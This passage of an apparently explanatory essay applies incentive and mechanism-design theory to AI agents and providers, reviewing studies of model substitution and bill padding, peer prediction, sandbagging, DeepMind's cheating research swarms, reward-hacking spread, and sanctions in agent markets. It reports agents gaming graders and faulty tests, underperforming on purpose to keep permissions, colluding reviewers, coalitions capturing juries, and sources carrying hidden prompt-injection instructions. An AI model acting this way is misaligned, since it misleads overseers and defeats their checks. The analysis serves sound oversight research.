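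The second phase resembles a second-price auction. Suppose provider A's honest service leaves the customer with 6 per query after the bill, and provider B's leaves 5. A wins but only has to match B, so it can keep the difference. The customer ends up with about 5, the "second-best service" of the title. The rule is incentive compatible only in a weaker sense than usual. Each provider has a strategy that is nearly its best whatever the others do, but that strategy is honest only in the test phase.

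Cao and colleagues also prove that no such rule can guarantee the customer any fixed fraction of A's extra value. A can always pretend to be only slightly better than B. To get A to reveal more, the customer would have to promise it more queries, and if the possible quality levels were spaced closely enough, the promises would exceed the number of queries available.

The theorem's description of A's best strategy in the second phase seems to contain a slip. Suppose A's good model gives answers worth 10 and costs 4 to run, so an honest bill of 4 leaves the customer with 6. If A switched to a model that costs 3.5 and gives answers worth 9, but still billed 4, the customer would get 5 and A would earn 0.5. If A instead kept the good model and padded the bill to 5, the customer would still get 5, but A would earn 1. Under the study's assumption that a better model adds at least as much value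 as cost, padding is at least as profitable as substitution until the bill reaches its maximum length. The printed formula makes the cheaper model look more profitable because it counts padded tokens as a cost to A, while the rest of the analysis treats them as free. The customer's guarantee still holds, but A would probably use the promised model and pad the bill.

The evaluation simulated a million queries and three providers, each choosing among three models. It used recorded answers to a network-flow problem, and each provider followed one of six scripted strategies. The provider with the best model earned the most, on average, from the strategy in the theorem. When it used that strategy, neither rival could win the second phase. Complete honesty earned nothing, but only because the study sets each provider's price equal to the cost of honest service. Real providers usually have a profit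 margin, so they have more to lose from being dropped. None of the six scripts combined the good model with moderate padding.

The rule needs a lot of queries. With the simulation's settings, a test batch is about 4,000 queries, and the unchecked phases take at least 48,000 of the million queries if honest service is worth its price. For a shop with 1,000 jobs, testing and unchecked work would take up about 950 or more under the same settings. Cao and colleagues suggest the rule for platforms that combine many users' queries, which seems right. Even there, the customer has to be trustworthy, because it would save money by cancelling the unchecked batches once the second phase is over. A provider that expects this has no reason to be honest in the test.

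### When part of the work goes unmeasured

A bonus for patches that pass the shop's tests rewards only what the tests measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examine jobs in which some parts are easier to measure than others. One example is paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing. Both can be right, because the bonus affects how much teachers work and how they divide their attention. In the refund job, a large bonus for passing tests could lead the provider to use its tokens on the tests and none on security.

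Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home-remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. Commercial building contracts often do, because commercial buyers can better specify and check quality. In their model of the home contractor, where the unmeasured part of the work is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

That result assumes that the worker will put in reasonable effort without a bonus and doesn't mind how to divide it. But under a fixed fee, a provider that pays for every token saves money by doing less work on both the measured and unmeasured parts, so the shop can't solve the problem just by dropping the bonus. Another of their suggestions, separating the tasks that are easy to measure from those that aren't, fits better. The shop could pay the provider by results for the patch and have its own staff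 review the security.

### Checking a few jobs

The shop can also inspect the work itself, for instance by checking whether the promised model did it. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition for deterrence in 1968:

chance of a check × penalty > gain from cutting corners

Here the gain is 2, so the penalty must be above 20 if the shop checks one job in ten, and above 200 if it checks one in a hundred. As with random audits of confidence reports, rarer checks require higher stakes.

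This version of the condition assumes that checks are always accurate. Suppose instead that a check detects careless work 80 per cent of the time but also flags careful work as careless 10 per cent of the time. If one job in ten is checked, the penalty must exceed 2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.7), or about 28.6. A careful provider would then lose about 0.29 per job on average to false flags, and would want a higher fee to compensate.

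Auditors who try to identify a model from its answers risk making false accusations. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers run the same model with different settings and default instructions, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares every provider with one reference copy can mistake these differences for model substitution. Even a correct finding of substitution doesn't prove fraud, since *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration among the possible causes. A penalty for misconfiguration could still be useful, because it would give the provider a reason to check its set-up.

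Gans and Holden (2026) add in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that rare audits reliably deter violations only if the evidence survives.

### Who bears the cost of effort

The basic contract depends on careful work costing the provider an extra 2. A company pays that cost, so a large enough bonus can make careful work worthwhile. The language model pays nothing to run the tests and therefore saves nothing by skipping them. If it skips them anyway, there must be another cause, perhaps its training or instructions. Promising the model money, as in the earlier prompt experiments, is not a reliable remedy.

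Some models do act as though effort were costly when a game charges for it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this with a game in which an agent could take a sure reward of 0.35 or give it up and pay a fee to uncover a danger facing another agent. If the agent helped, the team succeeded and the agent received a share of the team's reward, so helping paid off only if that share exceeded 0.35 plus the fee. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below this threshold and always helped when it was just above.

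Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9 per cent of the cases where helping left it worse off, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. It wasn't simply generous, because it almost stopped helping at a fee of only 0.15 in a version where the other agent also made choices. In both versions the fee was a number in the prompt, and a normal repair job includes no such number.

An agent that loses nothing by making an effort is closer to the worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed-wage case, who works without a bonus and is willing to divide effort as the employer prefers. The employer's main task is then to say how much attention each part of the job should get.

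## Rewards when the answer or the agent's ability cannot be checked

Bonuses, deposits and pivot charges work only if somebody eventually finds out whether the work succeeded, and often nobody can. Suppose several agents investigate why the shop's refunds keep failing, and each writes a report. The staff can't tell which report is right because they don't know the answer themselves.

A principal that cannot check agents' answers can still compare them. Peer prediction methods, which date from 2005, reward an agent according to how its answers relate to those of other agents. Rewarding simple agreement would fail, because agents that say "yes" to everything always agree. Many of the proposed methods avoid this problem only if the principal already knows what each agent expects the others to say. Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, consider that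 unrealistic and design a payment mechanism that learns these expectations over many rounds, though they tested it only in numerical simulations. Other methods don't need this knowledge because they compare answers across many questions.

### Scoring sources by informative agreement

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, apply this idea to search tools that summarise several web pages. Their method, Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), has four steps:

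1. A language model drafts a summary and splits it into separate factual claims.
2. A model reads each source and records whether it supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
3. The system scores each source by how informatively its stances agree with those of the others.
4. The system drops the sources that score below a threshold and writes the final summary from the rest.

The claims for judging a source come only from other sources, so no source can choose its own questions. The reward is a place in the summary, which is an allocation benefit. The score in the third step is

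score = agreement on the same claim − agreement between different claims

Suppose the reports on the refund fault lead to four claims, and only the first two are true. Agents A and B investigated carefully and give the same answers. C says "yes" to every claim, and D says the opposite of what it found.

| Agent | Claims 1 and 2 (true) | Claims 3 and 4 (false) | Agrees with B on the same claim | Agrees with B across different claims | Score |
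|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, yes | no, no | 100% | 33% | 0.67 |
| C | yes, yes | yes, yes | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| D | no, no | yes, yes | 0% | 67% | −0.67 |

The fifth column compares an agent's answer on one claim with B's answer on another, over all 12 possible pairings. C's "yes" matches B's answers equally often whether or not the two are answering the same claim, so C earns nothing. Two agents that both always say "yes" agree 100 per cent of the time on both measures, and also score zero. (TTS picks the pairings at random instead of using all 12, but C's score is still exactly zero.)

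With many claims, and sources that take a stance on all of them, the average score of one source against another is

2 × *t* × (1 − *t*) × informativeness of the source × informativeness of the other

where *t* is the share of claims that are true. Informativeness is the chance that a source supports a true claim minus the chance that it supports a false one. A source that is right about 80 per cent of claims of each kind has an informativeness of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Misreporting lowers this figure, so an honest source earns the highest average score, provided that the other sources are informative on average. If every source reversed its answers, however, all the scores would stay the same, because the two negative values multiply to a positive one. Han and colleagues note that no peer-prediction method can rule this out without prior knowledge of the agents' beliefs.

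The formula also implies that TTS needs some false claims. If every claim in the draft is true and every source supports it, *t* is 1 and every source scores zero, so the system would drop every source. Jiang and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, and their main tests always included false sources.

### How well the filter worked

The tests used about 2,400 questions from two datasets. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote four accurate paraphrases of a reference answer, one short accurate summary and two false sources. One of the false sources contained hidden instructions for the summarising model to ignore the other sources. The table shows how often the final summary answered the question correctly.

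| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary of all sources | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Summary of claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| TTS | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The improvement is large, but its cause is less clear. The hidden instructions probably caused ordinary summaries to fail so often, and Jiang and colleagues did not compare TTS with an ordinary filter for such instructions.

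The accurate paraphrases scored about 0.10 on average, and the false sources scored between 0.02 and 0.03. The short accurate source scored 0.04 on one dataset and 0.05 on the other, below the threshold of 0.06, because it addressed fewer claims. An honest agent that reports only the little it knows could be dropped for the same reason.

Another test used two accurate sources, four that contradicted every claim, and one with hidden instructions. A rule that scored sources by agreement with the majority ranked the four contradicting sources highest, and only 9.5 per cent of its summaries were correct. TTS scored the contradicting sources close to zero, and 74.2 per cent of its summaries were correct. But Jiang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.01 for this test. The accurate sources averaged 0.03, so the original threshold would usually have excluded them too. A source's score depends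 on the other sources in the pool, so the threshold is hard to set if a coordinator doesn't know how many of its agents are unreliable.

A small test on 43 questions used real web pages, with hidden instructions added to one of them. TTS answered 65.9 per cent correctly and the ordinary summary 46.3 per cent, a difference of about eight questions. The deceptive source scored 0.047 here, almost as high as the lowest-scoring accurate source (0.049).

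These experiments show that TTS can select better sources, but not that it makes sources more honest, because fixed prompts determined whether each source told the truth. The claim about honesty is based on theorems about authors who want to be included and weigh that against the effort of checking facts.

The theorem for a fixed threshold also needs far more claims than a summary contains. If an honest source scores 0.1 on average, as in the tests, the theorem needs about 5,400 claims to guarantee that a source gains at most a tenth of the value of inclusion by falsifying half of its stances. In practice, far fewer claims were enough to separate the sources, so the bound is very conservative, but it guarantees little about any single summary. Jiang and colleagues also prove a version without this requirement, in which the chance of inclusion rises linearly with the score. Scores can range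 from −1 to 1, so if a score of zero gives a 50 per cent chance, a score of 0.1 gives at most 55 per cent. Careful research would then be worthwhile only if the effort amounted to less than a twentieth of the value of inclusion.

### When the agents share a model

The theorems assume that sources make mistakes independently, which is unlikely to hold for agents built on the same model. Suppose four agents share a model, judge 80 per cent of claims correctly and make the same mistakes. A fifth agent uses a different model, judges 90 per cent correctly and makes its mistakes independently. If half the claims are true, any two of the four always agree when judging the same claim and agree half the time when judging different claims, so they score 0.5 against each other. The fifth agent agrees with each of them on 74 per cent of claims and scores 0.24. Each of the four averages about 0.44 across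 its peers, so the most accurate agent gets the lowest score.

Jiang and colleagues recognise that near-duplicate sources are a problem and suggest removing them beforehand. This works for copied text, but it would not catch two agents that misread the same error log in the same way and described it in different words.

Using several models is of limited help because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on a standard set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points, and more accurate models agreed more on their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote was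 right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Copies of a model can also agree without doing the work. If they all accept any claim that sounds technical, their answers match on each claim but vary between claims, so subtracting their agreement across different claims doesn't remove the reward.

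Deliberate coordination on a single false story is even worse. If four agents reverse every answer and two honest ones don't, each liar scores 0.1 and each honest agent −0.3. The bloc in the experiment was easier to defeat because it contradicted true and false claims alike. Jiang and colleagues accept that agreement alone gives no reason to prefer one dissenting source to ten that contradict it, and suggest giving more weight to sources with a good reputation. A coordinator could also check a few claims itself, which would reveal some of the agents' shared errors.

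### Hiding an ability

TTS uses peer prediction to find out what agents know. Bergemann and colleagues consider a principal that also doesn't know what an agent wants or what it can do. Their framework assumes that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. Passing a hard test therefore shows that the agent has the ability, but an agent that fails may either lack it or be hiding it.

Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. Here an agent does it to get better treatment after the test, whereas in the Confidence Game it might under-report to protect its reputation. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse on purpose when told that a high score would lead to restrictions or removal of the ability. They add that repeated selection could produce the same behaviour in a model that doesn't understand its situation, if developers keep retraining the models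 they catch misbehaving and leave the others alone.

A principal could combine tests, interviews and permissions in endless ways. The revelation principle, a standard result extended to this setting, narrows the search. Suppose that under some procedure, a strong agent would fail a test on purpose and receive wide permissions as a result. The principal could instead ask the agent how able it is and give it the same permissions if it reveals that it is strong. The outcome is the same, and the agent has no reason to lie because it already gets what its best lie would have obtained. The principal therefore needs to consider only procedures in which the agent reveals its type and then acts as recommended.

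Honesty still requires a concession under the principle, since the strong agent in this example keeps the permissions it would have got by cheating. The principal must also keep its promise. If the shop tightens the rules after an agent reveals its strength, the next agent has a reason to hide its own.

### What it takes to make an agent reveal its ability

Bergemann and colleagues apply this to an agent that acts under a cap, such as a spending limit. Suppose an agent issues refunds, and the correct refund is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. The agent knows the correct amount but prefers to pay somewhat more. This excess is its bias, and its ability is the largest refund it can process. The shop tests the agent and then sets a cap.

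If the shop knew the bias, the best cap would be $100 minus the bias, or the agent's own limit if that is lower. The cap affects only refunds that the agent would otherwise set above it. The agent still overpays by the full bias on the smallest of these and underpays by $100 minus the cap on the largest. The best cap makes these two errors equal.

Now suppose a weak agent can process up to $80 and has a bias of $10, while a strong one can process up to $100 and has a bias of $40. The best caps are $80 for the weak agent and $60 for the strong one. But the strong agent prefers the higher cap, so it fails the test on purpose and gets $80. To prevent this, the shop must never lower the cap as proven ability rises. If the two kinds are equally common, the shop does best by giving both a cap of about $71. The average squared error is then 11 per cent higher than if the shop could see each agent's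 ability. Because the result of the test no longer affects the cap, the test is useless, and Bergemann and colleagues prove that this is true in general when bias rises with ability.

If the biases were reversed, the weak agent would get a cap of $60 and the strong one $90. The strong agent would willingly reveal its ability, and the weak one would want the higher cap but couldn't pass the test. The shop would therefore lose nothing by not knowing abilities in advance.

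In both cases the only reward for revealing ability is permission to do more. A bonus for passing the test would also work, and the weak agent couldn't collect it. The strong agent in the first case would accept the $60 cap if the bonus were slightly larger than its loss from not having the $80 cap. If refunds run from 0 to 1 instead of $0 to $100, the agent's own average squared error is 0.17 under the lower cap and 0.07 under the higher one, so a bonus of about 0.1 would be enough. Under the framework's general conditions, such a bonus can support any schedule of caps when agents can only understate their ability. The shop would lose only the bonus, provided the agent values it.

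The shop also has to know how bias changes with ability, which is probably the hardest thing to find out about a new model. If it wrongly assumes that stronger agents are better aligned, it gives its loosest cap to the agent with the largest bias.

All of this is theory about utility maximisers. Bergemann and colleagues ran no experiments, and the sandbagging studies they cite show that the problem can occur but don't test their solution. Researchers could test whether a model responds to such incentives by telling it that its test score will set its spending limit. In one condition a higher score would raise the limit, and in the other it would lower it. A model that responds to the incentive should underperform only when a higher score lowers the limit.

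### Two reviewers as a check on each other

Bergemann and colleagues also use peer scoring, but to control agents' actions as well as their reports. In their example, adapted here to the refund patch, two reviewers examine a patch that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If it is sound, neither finds a fault. If it is faulty, exactly one reviewer finds the fault, and it is equally likely to be either one. The shop wants to release only sound patches, but both reviewers want every patch released.

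A reviewer that finds a fault knows that the other reviewer found nothing. One that finds nothing believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other also found nothing. Because these beliefs differ, the shop can treat each report as a forecast of the other report and score it with a proper scoring rule.

| Report | Score if the other says "no fault" | Score if the other says "fault" |
|---|---|---|
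| "No fault" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Fault" | 1 | −1 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer that finds a fault scores 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it. A reviewer that finds nothing expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 by saying so, and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 by inventing a fault. Honest reporting therefore scores 2/9 more in both cases. The shop also subtracts whatever each reviewer would gain from a release, and imposes an unlimited penalty on any reviewer that breaks the agreed rule.

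With rewards like these, the principal can get agents to carry out any plan within their abilities, as long as different types of agent have different beliefs about the others. This condition is demanding. The score can't distinguish a reviewer with a hidden aim from an honest one if both expect the same reports from their partners, which seems likely when both are copies of one model. The principal must also know what each type believes.

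Honesty is also only one possible equilibrium. Suppose reviewer A always says "fault" and reviewer B always says "no fault", and neither reads the patch. A scores 1 and B scores 1/9, and either would score less by switching. No patch is ever released, and A earns more than the 2/3 it would average if both were honest. Bergemann and colleagues require only that honesty be one equilibrium, and leave preventing collusion to later work.

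### Peer scores as a training reward

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) trained a language model with peer prediction, which scores answers without using the correct one. The score measures how much model A's answer helps a small "expert" model predict model B's answer. If the expert gives B's answer a probability of 0.2 before it reads A's answer and 0.6 afterwards, A scores the natural logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.2, or about 1.1.

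They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert had about one sixtieth as many parameters as the model in training. Training on the direct judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well, perhaps because a deceptive answer can persuade a judge without helping to predict what others say, as peer prediction requires.

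This is good evidence that peer prediction can work as a training reward without the model having to calculate its best answer or want a payoff. But the evidence covers only deception that the researchers introduced themselves. The same training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model, so it may not remove the errors and exaggerations that a model already has.

The answers used for scoring came from four copies of Llama, and only one of them had instructions to deceive. Most answers were therefore honest attempts, and a lie did little to help predict them. The accompanying theorem assumes that all the models share the same prior beliefs. Under that assumption, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues prove a weaker version for large and varied groups whose beliefs differ, but neither theorem covers collusion. A developer that trained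 agents on each other's answers would have to ensure that most of those answers were honest from the start.

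## Peer reports and sanctions in a group of research agents

Scoring by agreement compares agents' answers without requiring any agent to accuse another. Agents that can read each other's work can also report cheating directly. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, about a quarter of the agents objected to cheating by others, but the cheating continued until no problems were left.

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues describe the experiment in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). They wanted to observe how a large group of agents collaborates and had not planned to study cheating. According to Constantin's *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (2026), they gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a shared set of 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. The agents had a public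 message board, private messages and a shared library. When the automatic grader accepted a submission, the system copied it to the library for all the agents to study. The instructions forbade any attempt to get round the grader, on penalty of zero credit for the submission.

The group proved 37 of the conjectures in 57 minutes. Then one agent found a way to get unproved statements accepted, and the grader marked the other 34 as solved within 27 minutes. The set included problems mathematicians had never solved, and this was about twice the earlier pace, so the speed alone could have alerted a coordinator.

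Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that nine of the 100 agents ignored the rule and cheated, five held back at first and then joined in, 24 refused and objected, and 62 never found out about the trick. Of the 38 agents that knew about it, nearly two thirds refused to use it.

### Why the objections failed

The objectors messaged cheating agents, posted on the board, filed bug reports and proposed fixes. One stopped working in protest. Another demanded that the organisers strip the cheating agents of credit and reopen the problems, which would have been a sensible remedy. But no agent had the power to do that, and nobody was monitoring the bug-report channel. One agent protested publicly only when no problems were left.

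The rules of the competition also put the objectors at a disadvantage. A problem left the pool as soon as the grader accepted a solution, so an agent working on a real proof could lose its problem to one that cheated with much less effort. According to Clark, this helped persuade the five agents that changed sides. Some agents also saw false proofs enter the library and concluded that the threat of zero credit was a bluff.

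They were right about that. The library showed that the grader was accepting the cheats, so by Becker's condition the threatened penalty was a weak deterrent. The threat may have restrained the five agents at first, but the instruction not to cheat could have done so by itself. Nobody applied a sanction, so the experiment can't show what effect a real one would have had. The experiment was also run only once. At least one objector suspected that its behaviour was being tested, so agents in ordinary work might object less often.

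### Juries that can retract and expel

DeepMind's follow-up, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, published on 4 December 2026, gave the agents ways to punish cheating. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*, 100 agents, most of them using the newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Argon models, again worked on 71 conjectures. The study covered 37 conditions in more than 200 simulations.

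When the agents had the governance tools, they retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without punishing any honest agent. Nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other. Without the tools, 44 to 50 per cent of proofs were fraudulent, close to the 48 per cent (34 of 71) in the first experiment.

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the tools deter cheating. Retraction removes bad work and expulsion removes bad agents, so the library would end up clean even if no agent became less willing to cheat. The result also covers all the tools together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Deterrence would show up as fewer fraud attempts by agents that had just seen an expulsion than by agents that hadn't.

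For a principal that only wants a reliable library, removal may be enough. It could also change agents' choices indirectly. If a retraction puts the conjecture back in the pool, honest agents no longer lose problems to cheating ones, and that loss was one of the pressures that led agents to change sides in the first experiment.

The juries failed when about half of the agents formed a dishonest coalition, which could then take over the juries and use them to remove honest agents. This may be because a coalition's control of juries grows faster than its share of the agents. If the system draws five jurors at random from 100 agents and the majority decides, a coalition of 30 controls about 16 per cent of juries, and a coalition of 50 controls half. If those 50 expel ten honest agents, they control about 61 per cent of juries drawn from the remaining 90, so each wrongful expulsion makes the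 next one easier.

Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better. Their membership presumably depends less on which group has the most agents, but still depends on whoever appoints them. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested a dishonest authority in a simulated town where agents from three organisations could steal, punch and set fire to buildings. One organisation ran the central service that enforced the rules. When that organisation cheated, the service allowed 71 crimes by the organisation's agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of the organisation's false reports against innocent agents. The other agents kept filing reports that had no effect, and none proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it.

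When each organisation instead checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Two of the three researchers designed the record system, though they registered their plans in advance and published the data. A bigger limitation for research work is that such a system can block only what its rules describe. The grader in the first DeepMind experiment also followed fixed rules, and an agent found something they didn't cover.

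### Eight versions of one market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tests several kinds of sanction in a simulated marketplace. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one good. Making a unit lowered its utility by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other goods raised it by 3, so it had to trade. In any trade, it could take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. Agents were prompted to maximise their own utility and told they had no obligation to cooperate. They could always send messages and see how each partner had treated them before.

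Ng and Shen ran this market once with no extra rules and once with each of seven extra rules. They also introduced scripted cheats that broke every deal. There were four from round 51, eight from round 101 and 16 from round 151, when they made up nearly half of all traders. The table shows the honest agents' average utility, added up over the rounds.

| Rule added | How it worked | Rounds 1–50 (no cheats) | Rounds 151–200 (16 cheats) | All 200 rounds |
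|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | A neutral program carried out a trade if both sides handed it over | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents could cut links and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program warned, fined and then suspended repeat offenders | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A signatory that broke a contract paid the victim 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
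| Public reputation | Everyone saw a score based on past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Judge | A complaint cost 1; a guilty agent paid 5 and the victim received 3 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent could pay 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The scripted cheats were coded to always break the deal, so no penalty could deter them, and a rule could protect the market from them only by keeping them out of trades. The results fit this well. The regulator made no difference in the first 50 rounds, when there were no cheats to suspend, and in the last 50 the honest agents did better with it than without it.

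The first 50 rounds are better evidence about deterrence, since only language models were trading and they could change their behaviour. Even in these rounds, utility was much lower with costly sanctions (189) than in the market without rules (318). Ng and Shen think agents were unwilling to pay for punishments that would benefit everyone. That can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had paid, the market should have done about as well as the one without rules. Perhaps the agents punished each other often, which would have lowered utility quickly because each unit spent destroyed four in total. They may also have traded less for fear of punishment.

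The judge has a similar problem. A successful complaint leaves the victim 2 better off and the offender 5 worse off, so the group loses 3 overall. The group ends up poorer unless the threat of complaints prevents enough bad trades to make up for that loss.

The penalty for breaking a contract was twice the value of a traded unit to the agent that consumed it, yet agents broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. Some of these breaches may have involved scripted cheats, so the figure doesn't show that language models ignored the penalty. The agents mostly avoided contracts, making 2,717 trades in the market with contracts and 12,563 in the market without rules.

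The mediator, which works by removing the option to cheat, did best. Agents used it for 58 per cent of trades. Ng and Shen report no cheating in the rest, though they apparently count only trades between honest agents, and they suggest that having a mediator available discouraged cheating. If so, the mediator changed how agents chose to act, but the same agents might have dealt honestly without it. The market without rules was fairly stable, and its utility fell by only 11 per cent between the first and last 50 rounds.

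Each rule had only one run, but a later test of the mediator gives some idea of how much luck may matter. Ng and Shen replaced the scripted cheats with language models and wrote six versions of the models' instructions. The most effective version reduced honest agents' utility by 13 per cent, while the first raised it by 14. They think the first group accidentally provided useful trade, but ordinary variation between runs could be that large. The five middle totals in the table are all within 12 per cent of the market without rules, so their order isn't reliable. The gap between the mediator and costly sanctions is much harder to attribute to chance.

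The most effective attack relied partly on false peer reports. The attackers mentioned a real trade and added a claim about motive, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for somebody else. Agents could check the trade against the public record but not the motive. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28 per cent. Cruder accusations had done little harm because agents could check and dismiss them. A system that acts on peer reports would therefore be safer if it accepted only claims that others can verify.

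### Copying a shortcut that passed

In the first DeepMind experiment, the trick spread after the grader had accepted it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the effect of acceptance in 17 preregistered experiments. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. The record usually marked a submission as accepted if it had passed the visible tests.

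In live teams, 94 per cent of agents that saw an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the cheats came from the teams themselves. A problem that encourages cheating would lead one agent to put a cheat in the record, and would probably lead the next agent to cheat even without seeing it.

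Other experiments avoid this problem by giving agents a record prepared in advance. On the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 44 per cent of agents broke the rule when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 96 per cent did when it contained one, so the example still raised cheating by about 52 percentage points. The increase was 77 points for GPT-4.1 and 41 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

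Much of the cheating by agents who had seen no example of it came from one sentence, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents who worked alone with this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence. The sentence offered no payment, but agents learned from it what the system measured, and many then ignored the rule about how to do the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a bonus draws effort away from unmeasured work, and here describing the measurement had a similar effect.

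Vaid also tested whether news of a sanction would deter agents from cheating. One version of the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had received a penalty. The share of agents that copied the cheating fell from 96 to 68 per cent. These agents had received no penalty themselves, and neither they nor their work had been removed, so the added line changed what some of them chose to do. But the line mentioned both the reversal and the penalty, and the reversal alone might have had the same effect.

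Rejecting a cheat but leaving it in the record gave limited protection against further cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Later agents can still see the code in a rejected entry, and that code passes the faulty test. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting such entries would stop the spread. If it did, removing bad work would also change later agents' choices by taking away the example.

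Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than afterwards. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record showed a cheat without a label, compared with 82 per cent if it marked the cheat as accepted. This may help to explain why DeepMind's objectors had so little influence, since the grader had already accepted the false proofs. When cheats were unlabelled, one cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat if nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

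A teammate's word alone seems to matter less. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested 1,260 agents on seven models, working in teams on similar impossible tasks. The agents cheated 66.2 per cent of the time when a scripted teammate admitted to cheating, 55.7 per cent when it said it had reported the faulty test, and 62.9 per cent when it stayed silent. Each agent had a different problem and saw no accepted code, so it had neither a solution to imitate nor proof that cheating had worked. Some models also cheated nearly always or never, which left little room for a teammate to influence them.

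Ozer and colleagues told half the teams that a human auditor would read the chat. The instructions forbade agents to discuss their tasks there, but the notice doubled such discussion. Agents may have seen an audited chat as a good place to report the faulty test. The notice mentioned no penalty, so the result is evidence about surveillance more than punishment. Still, it shows that a coordinator can't assume watched agents will follow the rules more closely.

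### Whether an agent without memory can be deterred

Johnson (2026) argues in *Deliberative Curation* that sanctions have to work differently on agents without memory. Deterrence requires an agent to know about past punishments or expect future ones. An agent that starts each job with an empty context may not know that the system punished it for an earlier one. The system can still contain the agent by limiting how often it contributes, suspending its privileges or banning it, because these measures work whether or not the agent understands them.

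Johnson allows that sanctions might still deter an agent that keeps a memory, or its operator, who can pause and repair the agent. The proposal treats broken agents differently from dishonest ones. Random errors lead to a temporary quarantine with no mark on the agent's disciplinary record, while errors that consistently favour bad contributions lead to sanctions. The simulation of this protocol never used the sanctions, so these claims are untested.

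Some of Vaid's results support the point about memory. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on the next problem, even though that problem's record was empty. Among agents that had seen an empty record the first time, 32 per cent cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 against 32 per cent. Starting a new conversation removed most of the bad example's effect, and it would presumably remove most of a punishment's effect too.

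But the audit experiment suggests that an agent doesn't need its own memory of a sanction to respond to it. Many agents behaved differently after reading about a teammate's penalty, even though they hadn't experienced it themselves. A coordinator could put the same kind of notice in every new agent's context. The agent would need to read it before choosing, but that is easier to arrange than a lasting memory.

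Memory does not guarantee deterrence either. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used a simulated town based on an earlier design in which agents have three kinds of memory. In one study, victims could report a crime from anywhere, and the town punished offenders when it could prove the report. A signed record of every action raised the share of proven reports from 42 to 92 per cent. But sanctioned agents typically committed another crime within one hour of game time, and some targeted the agents that had reported them.

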